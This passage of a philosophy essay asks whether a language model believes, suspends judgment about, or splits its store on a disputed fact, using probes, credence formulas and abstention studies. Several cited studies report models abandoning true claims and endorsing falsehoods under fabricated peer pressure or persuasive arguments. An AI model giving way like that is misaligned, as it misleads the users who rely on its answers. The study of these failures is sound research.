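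In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel roughly as we expect of someone who believes it. A person who believes that Brandt studied at Uppsala will normally say so when asked, look for her thesis in Uppsala, and be surprised if the university has no record of her. On this account, belief depends on how closely the person matches the overall pattern, and no single disposition is essential. Some mismatches can be excused, for example when the person wants to deceive someone.

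On this account, a person can partly believe something. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) discusses someone who slowly forgets an old acquaintance's surname. There may be a long period when the name would come to mind in some situations but not in others. Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist that the person either believes or doesn't believe that this is the acquaintance's name. Once we have described what the person would do in each situation, there is no further fact about whether they believe it.

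The model seems to be in a similar state, except that it gives a rival answer where a forgetful person might give none. Answering "Uppsala" seven times out of ten partly matches the pattern for believing it. But open questions test only one disposition. A judge should also ask the model whether each university is correct, and ask it to draw conclusions that depend on the answer. Asking "Which country did she live in?" wouldn't help, because both universities are in Sweden. A better question is "Which big city was closest when she was writing her thesis?", since Uppsala is near Stockholm and Lund is near Malmö.

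*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) reports early tests of this kind on models with about 100 million parameters. On zsRE, a set of questions such as which team a player belongs to, the models gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 69.5 percent of pairs. On Wikidata5m, which has statements about people to complete, the figure was 25.8 percent. The lower figure is weak evidence against belief, because some of the statements have several correct completions. For example, one statement is about an award that Mary Good received, and either a medal or a place in a hall of fame counts as correct, so a model could give both answers without contradicting itself.

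Hase and colleagues also tested inferences. When a model correctly accepted a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it also got a consequence such as "A viper has a brain" right 85.6 percent of the time. But when it rejected the consequence, it rejected the original statement only 16.5 percent of the time. They conclude that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

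The models were much more consistent when they were right. On zsRE, answers to paraphrased questions agreed 91.8 percent of the time when the model answered the original question correctly, and 61.4 percent when it didn't. Editing the weights to correct a wrong answer raised agreement to 94.5 percent, so an engineer can create consistency that the model lacked. The edit also changed about a fifth of the model's other answers, whereas a person who corrects one mistaken belief doesn't normally change so many others.

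Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask more broadly whether language models have beliefs and desires in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that the models have internal representations of the world on all the leading theories of representation, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. A switch from "Uppsala" to "Lund" is a small additional reason to doubt that a model has such dispositions, but its disposition could be unstable about one chemist and stable about almost everything else.

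### Belief as a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think behaviour is too thin a basis for identifying a model's beliefs. One can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a language model can't spend its winnings. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker of truth, something that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four criteria for such a marker, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

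- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change the reading.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing text, in the way one relies on a belief.

Coherence is the criterion that bears directly on paraphrases, but it applies to the marker rather than to the model's answers. Suppose a probe outputs "true" for both "Ada Brandt took her doctorate at Uppsala" and "Uppsala gave Ada Brandt her PhD", and "false" for the same sentences about Lund. The marker would then be coherent even though the model's answers are not, which would support the view that the model believes the Uppsala claim and that its "Lund" answers are slips. If the probe's output changed with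 the wording, the marker would not support attributing either belief to the model.

Uniformity means that the same marker, read in the same way, should work across subjects such as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the careers of chemists. Researchers often look for a "direction", meaning a combination of the model's internal numbers that is high for true sentences and low for false ones. In a perfectly uniform model, one direction would do this for every sentence. If the direction were high for true sentences about cities but low for true sentences about chemists, the model would fail the test, because nobody could read the marker without knowing which rule applied to the subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between perfect uniformity and having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject.

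The requirement matters for Brandt because researchers have to train and check a probe on facts the model clearly ought to know, and the training text is split sixty to forty on the fact about her. They would have to train the probe on other facts, such as facts about cities, and then apply it to the claims about Brandt. If the model's marker of truth isn't uniform across subjects, a reading of "true" for Uppsala might not show that the model believes that claim.

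Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that the direction of truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. This is weak evidence against uniformity, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't conclude that a model without a uniform marker has no beliefs. Such a model might track the truth in a different way for each subject, and so have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them. Uniformity is required partly because researchers need something they can use, and with better methods they may find a common system where current probes find only separate pieces.

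To test whether the model uses the marker for "Ada Brandt studied at Uppsala", one could push it towards "false" and then ask a question that doesn't mention the degree, such as which university library a biographer should contact. If the model stopped recommending Uppsala, the marker would have some of the effects of a belief. The evidence for belief would be weaker if only the answer to "true or false?" changed.

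No single criterion is enough to show that a model believes a claim. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent when negated sentences were added, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is too weak a test because many properties other than truth are just as coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

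A probe for Brandt could have the same problem. What most training documents say is usually true, as it is here with Uppsala, so a probe that detected only the majority view would look like a probe for belief. A better test would use claims that most documents get wrong, such as Jia and colleagues' example of magnets relieving arthritis. If a probe on OLMo classified that claim as true, the model might believe it, or the probe might be detecting the majority view. To find out which, one would have to alter the marker and see how the model used it.

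### Belief as a degree of confidence

Hofweber and colleagues offer a way to turn token probabilities into a credence. One asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?", adds up the probabilities of all replies that assent ("yes", "indeed") and all replies that dissent ("no", "never"), and ignores the rest:

credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent).

Suppose we ask the model, "Is it the case that Ada Brandt took her doctorate at Uppsala?" It gives assenting replies a total probability of 0.48, dissenting ones 0.32, and evasive ones 0.20. Excluding the evasive replies, its credence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. If we instead ask, "Is it the case that Uppsala gave Ada Brandt her PhD?", assent gets 0.36 and dissent 0.39, so the credence is 0.36/0.75, or 0.48. The formula therefore assigns two credences to what is supposed to be one proposition. Always using the form "Is it the case that *p*?" doesn't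 prevent this, because *p* itself can be worded in different ways.

Reporting the range, from 0.48 to 0.60, seems the most honest option, although a single odd wording can stretch it. Taking the first wording as the official one would be arbitrary, and the average of the two, 0.54, depends on which wordings the tester happened to include.

The gap is also less serious than the switch in answers makes it look. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that aims at truth should have coherent credences, because incoherent ones are needlessly inaccurate. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), added up over all the claims. Applied to the two wordings as if they were separate claims, the scores are:

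| | Credences of 0.60 and 0.48 | Credence of 0.54 for both |
|---|---|---|
| If Brandt studied at Uppsala | 0.4304 | 0.4232 |
| If she didn't | 0.5904 | 0.5832 |

Lower scores are better, so the model would do better with 0.54 for both wordings, no matter where Brandt studied, but only by 0.0072. In general, a gap of *d* between two wordings adds *d*²/2 to the score, so for a model that went from 0.95 to 0.05, the gap would add 0.405, about 56 times as much. Both models would change from "yes" to "no" under greedy decoding, but only the second is badly incoherent.

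The small gap counts against a confident belief. On a common view, believing a claim outright requires a credence well above one half. Neither 0.60 nor 0.48 is high enough, so at most this model leans towards Uppsala.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that a model fresh from pretraining has credences in the full sense, because its internal states don't aim at truth. If I believe I'm the head chef at a French restaurant and I'm not, I've made a mistake, but I can imagine it without making one. Pretraining rewards matching the frequencies in the training text, so 0.6 is the right probability for Uppsala wherever Brandt actually studied. Later training that rewards truthful answers can make the same internal states aim at truth and so turn them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weakened by the fact that human raters reward what they take to be true.

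If Hofweber and colleagues are right, inconsistent answers from a chatbot are hard to interpret, because they might result from a failure to be rational or from faithfully learning contradictory text. They think that telling these causes apart requires training models on text whose coherence researchers control.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a more general doubt. They think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, by which they mean real mental states that help cause behaviour. Even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may fail:

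- A model's own report ("I'm 75 percent sure") comes from random sampling, so it might have reported a different number.
- The share of repeated answers that say "Uppsala" depends on the user's settings. If that share is 60 percent at a temperature of 1, it would be about 69 percent at 0.5 and 55 percent at 2, with no change in the model's parameters.
- Output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions.

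Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at the temperature used in training, normally 1, avoids an arbitrary choice of setting. But they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should reflect a credence. The difference between 0.60 and 0.48 supports their caution, because if the model has a single credence, at least one of those numbers measures it poorly. The model could still have a credence, since two measures of the same quantity can disagree.

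### One belief behind incompatible answers

If there is a single credence behind the answers, it should predict how the model responds to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each of 500 cases in each setting, they asked a model for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then estimated a single number *z* between 0 and 1 from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

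log-odds of "yes" = *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) × log-odds of *z*,

where *a* is the question's general pull towards yes or no, and *b* is how strongly the answer depends on the belief.

This would allow one belief to produce incompatible answers. Suppose *z* is 0.6 for "Ada Brandt studied at Uppsala" and *b* is 1. If one wording has no pull and another has a pull of −0.49, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.60 to the first and 0.48 to the second. Data on one chemist can't test this explanation, because some value of *a* will fit any pair of numbers. A test would need both wordings tried on many people. If the second wording lowers the log-odds by about 0.49 for nearly all of them, the pull comes from the wording, and the model may have a steady credence about each person. If it raises the log-odds for some people and lowers them for others unpredictably, a single credence about each person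 explains much less of the model's behavior.

In the experiments, one hidden number was enough to predict the most capable models well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, asking directly for the probability just once gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full estimate. This result partly answers Keeling and Street by giving a reason to trust reported probabilities, at least as predictors of other answers.

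Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one third, that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could bet at odds of two to one. These are equivalent for someone who maximises the expected result. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was a bet, but the presentation had little effect on the strongest models. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated thresholds most closely, ahead of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B.

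These results are good evidence that capable models can have something that works like a belief, and that some contradictory answers are compatible with it. They are less helpful about Ada Brandt, because the models were judging evidence supplied in the prompt (the patient's details or the transcript of the game), not recalling a fact on which their training text disagreed. The beliefs could also form during the task. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before reporting a probability, about half the variation in those probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

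### Related facts and social pressure

Someone who believes that Brandt studied at Uppsala will normally know or assume other things that fit with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that these related beliefs reveal more about what a model believes than repeating one question does. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then showed it a fabricated conversation in which every other AI agent gave the same wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent.

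Their alternative is a neighbour-consistency score. For a question with *m* related questions, or neighbours, it is

score = *p*(target) × [*p*(1) × *p*(2) × … × *p*(*m*)]^(1/*m*),

where each *p* is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Suppose the model always answers "Uppsala", and gets four related questions right 90, 90, 80 and 20 percent of the time. The product is 0.1296, its fourth root is 0.6, and so the score is 0.6. An ordinary average of the four would be 0.7. The formula punishes a single weak neighbour more heavily, and one that the model always gets wrong brings the score to zero.

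One of their examples shows why neighbouring facts are worth checking. A model correctly said in every sample that a certain railway began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine. But when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no, so it lacked the facts that should have supported its answer. When a misleading passage mentioned that Burnham Junction was in the county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

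Across four models, high-scoring facts held up better against misleading contexts. When Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35 percent of facts, the models were 10 to 12 points more accurate on the top group after one misleading message from a peer. That difference is useful but not huge, and the high-scoring facts were also easier and better known, which may simply mean they appeared more often in the training text. How far accuracy falls also varies a lot with the test. In a later experiment where all the peers were wrong, Qwen3's accuracy was still 62 percent for low-scoring facts and 81 percent for high-scoring ones, both far above 33.8 percent.

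Xu and colleagues build the neighbours from facts about the correct answer, so for Brandt some of them might be about where Uppsala University is or when it was founded. A model could answer those correctly even if it had stored no facts about Brandt. The neighbours would have to include facts that connect her to the university, such as who supervised her there.

Xu and colleagues also developed structure-aware training to make newly learned facts steadier. It trains a copy of the model to keep its answer to a question when other text comes before the question. On 100 facts that the original model had got wrong, training on paraphrases raised accuracy to 92.4 percent, but accuracy fell to 30.9 percent under pressure. Learning a fact in many wordings therefore didn't keep the model's answers steady. Adding structure-aware training gave 93.0 percent normally and 60.6 percent under pressure.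 A believer should still change their mind when the evidence is good, though, and Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to protect false claims from correction.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models to give up claims that hardly anyone doubts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat. They held 20-turn conversations with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, appealing to friendship and trust and arguing that a model trained on text can't really know anything. Every model at some point endorsed a falsehood or withdrew its commitment to the truth. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted longer and often recognized the appeals to friendship as a tactic, but the philosophical arguments still worked on them.

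The scoring may understate how stable the models are. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run. A model that gave way in 10 percent of runs would fail this test 41 percent of the time. The study also had no human participants for comparison. Sokol and colleagues found that the models didn't protect these particular claims as one would expect them to protect core beliefs, but they don't conclude that the models have no core beliefs.

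Sokol and colleagues contrast core beliefs with everyday ones, such as that a friend still lives in Germany, which people readily drop when someone tells them otherwise. Where Brandt studied would be an everyday belief for anyone except perhaps her family, so a model that switched from Uppsala to Lund because several people said Lund would be behaving much as a person might. Switching because the question was paraphrased would be different, since the new wording gives the model no new reason to think that Brandt studied somewhere else.

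### From inconsistency to no belief

The argument that the model doesn't believe Uppsala might go like this:

1. If the model believed that Brandt studied at Uppsala, it would say so whenever it got a question that means the same.
2. It sometimes says Lund instead.
3. So it doesn't believe that Brandt studied at Uppsala.

The first premise is too strong, because people don't meet that standard either. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72 percent of people chose a health programme described as saving 200 of 600 lives. Only 22 percent of another group chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. Nobody infers that the participants had no beliefs about the numbers. But the participants were choosing what to do, whereas the model is answering a question of fact. Schwitzgebel's forgetful acquaintance is a closer comparison, and in that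 case it seems wrong to say that the person simply has the belief.

It is more reasonable to assume that a believer gives the same answer in most ordinary circumstances and that any exceptions can be excused. The model could still believe Uppsala if all three "Lund" answers came from stilted or confusing wordings, but the wording would not excuse them if they came from plain questions that any user might ask.

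There is no agreed limit on how many inconsistent answers are compatible with belief, but a tester can get a baseline by asking the model the same ten questions about scientists whose universities nobody disputes. If the model gives the same answer nearly every time for those scientists but only seven times out of ten for Brandt, a general sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the difference. With a seven-to-three split, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of answers agree, or 53 percent. That is lower than the 61.4 percent for Hase and colleagues' small models on questions they got wrong. A nine-to-one split would give 80 percent, and the one exception would be much easier to attribute to an occasional slip.

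I would therefore not say that this model believes the answer is Uppsala, unless its internal marker of truth turned out to be much more consistent than its answers. But this argument doesn't show why the model might lack that belief. It could be suspending judgment, relying on different information in different circumstances, or have no attitude to the question at all.

### A stable answer might only reflect frequency

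Answering "Uppsala" under all ten wordings doesn't show that the model believes the claim, because models without the belief can do the same. A program that always gives the most common answer scored 100 percent for consistency on ParaRel. A model that gives Uppsala a probability of 0.6 under every wording would also pass.

What separates belief from mere frequency is that a believer treats the documents as evidence about Brandt. Suppose the hundred documents are independent, each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and Lund is the only alternative. Someone who began with no preference should then favour Uppsala by odds of

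(0.6/0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5^20,

or about 3,300 to one. If instead all sixty Uppsala documents copy one biography and all forty Lund documents copy another, there are really only two witnesses, and the odds are even. A frequency-matching model would give Uppsala 0.6 in both cases. Researchers could train one model on each set of documents and compare them. The copies would need some variation in wording, since verbatim repetition affects how well a model remembers a fact in the first place.

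The closest existing evidence is Li and colleagues' experiment with invented newspapers, in which the model favoured the kind of newspaper that had agreed with other texts. That looks like a simple form of trusting a source with a good record, although the model could also have learned it as a pattern in the text. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that learning it that way wouldn't by itself rule out belief. Training selects models for predicting text, much as evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth can help with both.

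## Deciding whether the model suspends judgment

If the hundred documents about Ada Brandt copy only two biographies, one for each university, someone who knew this and had no reason to trust one biographer more than the other should suspend judgment about where she took her doctorate. If the model is also suspending judgment, its answers of "Uppsala" and "Lund" are only guesses, which it gives because users ask for a name.

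The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defend evidentialism, the view that an attitude is justified if it fits the person's evidence. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) quotes their view that suspending judgment is the justified attitude when the evidence "on balance supports neither a proposition nor its negation". That covers a person with two equally credible biographies and a person with none, but not someone with a hundred independent documents, which would strongly favour Uppsala. Evidentialism is a theory of when one ought to suspend judgment, and a model could suspend judgment when it shouldn't or fail to when it should. A tester therefore also needs to know what suspending judgment is.

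### Suspending judgment and having no attitude

On the simplest theory, people suspend judgment about a claim when they believe neither the claim nor its negation. Jane Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that this isn't enough. Before reading her paper, most of her readers had no belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they weren't suspending judgment about it, because they had never considered the question. A model whose training text never mentions Ada Brandt would be in much the same position.

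Considering a question isn't enough to suspend judgment about it. Friedman imagines a reader who starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother was a juror at a bank robbery trial in 1970, but drops the subject when the plumber arrives. He has considered the question and believes neither answer, but he never reached a neutral view. Deliberately avoiding a belief isn't enough either. Someone terrified of spiders might refuse to form any opinion on how well they see because she can't bear to think about them. Similarly, a chatbot trained not to discuss people's private lives would decline to name Brandt's university whatever the documents said.

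Friedman rejects the proposal that a person who suspends judgment must lack a belief because of the state of their evidence, arguing that people can lose their reasons and stay agnostic. Suppose a man suspends judgment about whether Martians exist because he thinks nobody can find out. NASA then announces a test that could settle the matter, but has no results yet. The man no longer has his original reason for suspending judgment, but he is still just as undecided.

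Friedman concludes that suspending judgment involves a distinct attitude that expresses the person's indecision. Someone can be undecided and still favour one answer, so a lean of 0.6 towards Uppsala doesn't rule out suspension.

Philosophers disagree about what suspending judgment is. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, identifies it with a belief that one can't yet tell from one's evidence whether the claim is true. This explains why evidence can make suspension more or less reasonable, as it can any other belief. Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that it is an attitude to a question. Someone can suspend judgment about what the Earth's core is made of without having the concept of sulfur, so suspending can't require an attitude to every possible answer. She also thinks it involves an interest in finding out. Matthew McGrath objects that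 a person might suspend judgment and stop inquiring, for example because the evidence is too messy and better evidence may arrive next year. Friedman answers that suspension is like curiosity, which can persist while one does nothing about it.

Flamini (2024) rejects the assumption that suspending judgment requires neutrality, arguing that something we call suspension of judgment is a mental act compatible with belief. An example might be a juror who privately thinks the defendant is guilty but sets that belief aside until the defence has spoken.

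The choice between these accounts affects what to test. On Raleigh's account, the model would need some representation of its own evidence to suspend judgment. On Friedman's later account, we would expect a model that suspends judgment to look Brandt up if it had a search tool. On Flamini's account, the model could decline to answer and still believe that she studied at Uppsala.

### Why a credence of one half is not enough

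Raleigh reports an argument by Friedman that one can suspend judgment about a claim without having a credence near 0.5 in it. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced about whether each of ten unrelated chemists studied at Uppsala, so that one has a credence of 0.5 for each. The credence that all ten did is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, but Friedman thinks one can reasonably suspend judgment about that claim too. Raleigh adds that someone with a lottery ticket may reasonably suspend judgment about whether it will win, although the credence that it will is tiny. One can resist these intuitions, since the ticket holder could simply believe that the ticket will lose.

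A broader version of the theory avoids both cases by counting any credence other than exactly 0 or 1 as suspension. This version is of little use for language models because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If output probabilities were credences, a model would suspend judgment about everything, including whether Paris is in France.

Friedman argues that even the broad version is too narrow. An unmeasured table could have any of infinitely many exact lengths, too many for each to get a credence above zero. Yet with no evidence, one may surely suspend judgment about whether it is exactly two metres long. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that the lack of evidence doesn't require zero credence in any particular length, so one can still give two metres a little credence.

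Del Rio's other reply distinguishes two ways of lacking evidence. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has infinitely many tickets and one winner. Philo has a ticket and no idea what it is for, or whether it belongs to a lottery at all. Neither has any evidence that favours their own ticket over another. But Sophie knows enough to be certain that she will lose, and it is only Philo who can plausibly suspend judgment. (Del Rio still agrees with Friedman that suspension isn't any precise credence.)

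### No evidence and balanced evidence

A reader who knows nothing about Ada Brandt also differs from one who has read many documents that split evenly, even if both have a credence of 0.5. Let θ be the chance that the next document about her doctorate says Uppsala rather than Lund. Someone who has read nothing might treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this as Beta(1, 1). Each Uppsala document then adds one to the first number and each Lund document adds one to the second, so 49 of each give Beta(50, 50). For Beta(*a*, *b*),

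mean = *a*/(*a* + *b*), standard deviation = √[*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1))].

| | No documents, Beta(1, 1) | 49 documents on each side, Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Mean after ten more Uppsala documents | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Both readers should give "Uppsala" a probability of 0.5 in the next document. They differ in how sure they are that 0.5 is right, so ten new documents should change one reader's estimate more than the other's. Neither a single answer probability nor semantic entropy, which is calculated from the same answers, shows this difference.

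Asking the model more often doesn't help. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for scientific findings that would surprise a language model. The system asks the model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, counts the *k* answers of "true", and represents the model's belief as Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*). That may be good enough for ranking hypotheses. But suppose a model that has learned nothing about Brandt says "true" half the time when asked whether she studied at Uppsala. After 98 questions, the formula gives Beta(50, 50). The standard deviation is small because the tester asked many times, and it doesn't measure how many documents the model learned from.

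The last row of the table suggests a better test. Researchers could train one model on 49 documents for each university and an otherwise identical model on none, then give both the same new biography in the prompt. If the first model's answer changed less than the second's, its parameters would contain information about the amount of evidence that can't be read from the 0.5.

### What a model would have to do

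A person who suspends judgment will still guess if someone insists on a name. The switch from "Uppsala" to "Lund" is therefore compatible with suspension as long as the prompt leaves no room for anything else. A fair test would tell the model that it may say that the matter is unsettled. One could then say that it suspends judgment about Brandt's university if:

- it treats the question as open, for example by answering "no" when asked whether anyone has established where she studied;
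- it declines to assert either claim across the paraphrase set, and when asked about each university by name;
- it can give the conflict as its reason, and names Uppsala and Lund.

A model that confidently says "Uppsala" and then "Lund" under these conditions is not suspending judgment, because that would mean asserting neither. A model that says "I don't know" to some wordings and "Lund" to others isn't suspending judgment either. GPT-4o sometimes switched between "I don't know" and an answer in this way on SimpleQA.

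Saying "I don't know" every time isn't quite enough to show that a model suspends judgment. Raleigh imagines a simple creature that forms a belief when its evidence is good and otherwise does nothing. Its lack of belief is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it has no neutral opinion. The ability to explain its indecision would set the model apart from such a creature, though the example of the man who was agnostic about Martians suggests that someone can suspend judgment even when he can no longer give his reason.

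The explanation also needs a control, because a model could learn to say that sources disagree about any obscure person. The tester should ask the same questions about a chemist whose documents all agree, and ask the questions about Brandt to a twin model trained without the Lund documents. If the twin also reports a disagreement, the phrase is a habit that doesn't depend on conflicting documents.

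If Kalai and colleagues are right that benchmarks reward guessing, developers have been training models away from the behaviour that would count as suspending judgment. Current chatbots may therefore do badly on this test for a reason that has little to do with Brandt.

### Learned abstention and outside rules

Engineers have long built systems that can decline to answer. Schuster compares two designs for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, such as whether a tumour is benign or malignant. In an "attached" design, the classifier picks an answer as usual, and a separate rule withholds it if the confidence is below a threshold. In a "merged" design, abstaining is one of the outputs that the classifier learns to choose. One way to teach this is to charge it 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and some amount α for abstaining. If the likeliest answer has probability *p*,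 giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

*p* < 1 − α.

When α is 0.2, the classifier should abstain if its best answer has a probability below 0.8. A benchmark that counts "I don't know" as an error sets α to 1, so abstaining never improves the expected score.

Schuster argues that only the merged design resembles suspended judgment, because suspending is a response to the question itself. An attached rule addresses a different question, whether the answer is certain enough, after the classifier has already chosen "benign". One objection is that an attached rule with a threshold of 0.8 would abstain in exactly the same cases as an ideally trained merged system. This is a problem for anyone who defines suspension by behaviour, but less of one if suspension is an attitude, since two people can stay silent for different reasons.

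Merged abstention can still be shallow. Schuster describes an experiment in which researchers put a smudge on a tenth of a classifier's training images and labeled those images at random. The classifier learned to abstain when it saw the smudge, although none of the training labels was "abstain". Abstaining was sensible because the smudged images did have unreliable labels. But a language model could learn in the same way to say "I don't know" whenever a name looks obscure, without detecting any conflict between documents.

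Her analysis leaves out systems that generate text. In a language model, the same process produces "I don't know" and "Uppsala", so abstention learned in training is merged in her sense, while a rule that compares the model's answers from outside is attached. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on nine models, using 1,433 questions from six benchmarks that all require combining several facts. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each model answered the question directly and also in steps, by naming the founding members, naming their capitals and picking the northernmost. The researchers checked every breakdown by hand. If the two final answers differed in meaning, the rule replaced the direct answer with "I don't know".

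For example, the question could be which big city is nearest to the university where Brandt earned her doctorate. If the model's direct answer was "Stockholm", but its answer after first identifying the university as Lund was "Malmö", the user would see "I don't know".

The researchers compared the rule with asking the model "Are you sure?", and with a prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know" and gave 15 worked examples. The scores below are for GPT-5.1. Each score is the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers kept, so rejecting answers at random would score 0.50.

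| Benchmark | Direct answers correct | "Are you sure?" | Model may say "I don't know" | Disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.6% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| FRAMES | 72.4% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The rule did best on four of the six. It also helped weaker models. On Bamboogle, it caught 90 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, compared with 37 percent for "Are you sure?". Abstaining was also better than switching to the step-by-step answer, because both answers were wrong in 67 percent of the disagreements examined in the strongest models. The rule uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

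Another of their statistics is weaker evidence than it looks that the comparison separates correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.1's correct answers on Bamboogle were 20 times as likely to pass the comparison as to fail it. The ratio would be 19 for a model whose two answers agreed 95 percent of the time, whether right or wrong.

The rule can't catch an error that the model repeats. Judging by the published figures, the rule caught only about 42 percent of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on CRAG. Combining the rule with the question "Are you sure?" raised the score from 0.67 to 0.81, so the two methods catch different mistakes.

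Abstaining when the answers differ is a useful safeguard, but an unconvincing way to make the model suspend judgment. The model still answers "Stockholm" and "Malmö", a second model checks whether the answers match, and a program prints "I don't know" because they don't. Removing the program brings back the two answers. The system as a whole abstains only because the two answers differed, and it would have the same reason to abstain if the model had guessed both times. This weakens the claim that the whole system suspends judgment even if the model inside it doesn't. The case would be stronger if the model were given its own two answers and concluded from them that it couldn't tell which was right.

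Letting the model itself say "I don't know" is closer to suspending judgment than using an outside rule, but it was less reliable. For GPT-5.1, it scored below the outside rule on five of the six benchmarks.

### Looking for indecision inside the model

A model might be undecided internally and guess only because its training rewarded guessing. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) looked for signs of indecision inside Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They used the Jacobian lens, which is similar to the logit lens but accounts for how each layer typically affects the final one. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of words expressing support (such as "true"), refutation ("false", "myth") and hedging ("unclear", "disputed").

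The paper reports that the wording of its prompt skewed its first results, because the phrase "the answer to whether" invites words like "depends". When a prompt stated a user's false belief and ended "Based on my belief, the answer to whether ... is", hedging words outweighed refutation words in all 20 cases. The hedging was just as strong when the researchers put true beliefs into the same template, so it was not evidence of sustained indecision.

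A similar problem arose with prompts in which an authoritative source stated a true fact and a weaker source denied it. Refutation words were thousands of times more probable than in plain factual prompts, but most of the increase remained when the second source agreed with the first.

The ratio of refutation words to support words held up under the controls. With conflicting sources, refutation words were on average 5 to 50 times as probable as support words, depending on the layer. With agreeing sources, support words were 7 to 45 times as probable. The model therefore strongly favoured a verdict in both cases. When the researchers let it continue the conflicting prompts, it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases. It often called a true claim false because the last source had denied it.

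That is the opposite of suspended judgment, even though the prompts spelled out the disagreement. But the prompts ended "Therefore, the claim that ... is", which leaves little room for anything but a verdict, and the model could add only 12 tokens. It might have reported the disagreement if asked what the sources said. The second source also always denied the claim in the conflicting prompts and confirmed it in the agreeing ones, so the ratio may reflect the last source's statement more than any weighing of the two. Swapping the order of the sources would test this.

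## Deciding whether the model holds a divided store

A model that confidently answers "Uppsala" to one wording of a question and "Lund" to another seems to have stored two conflicting answers rather than to be undecided. Some philosophers think people also hold conflicting beliefs, because their beliefs are divided into fragments that are each coherent but guide them in different circumstances.

### Two maps of Princeton

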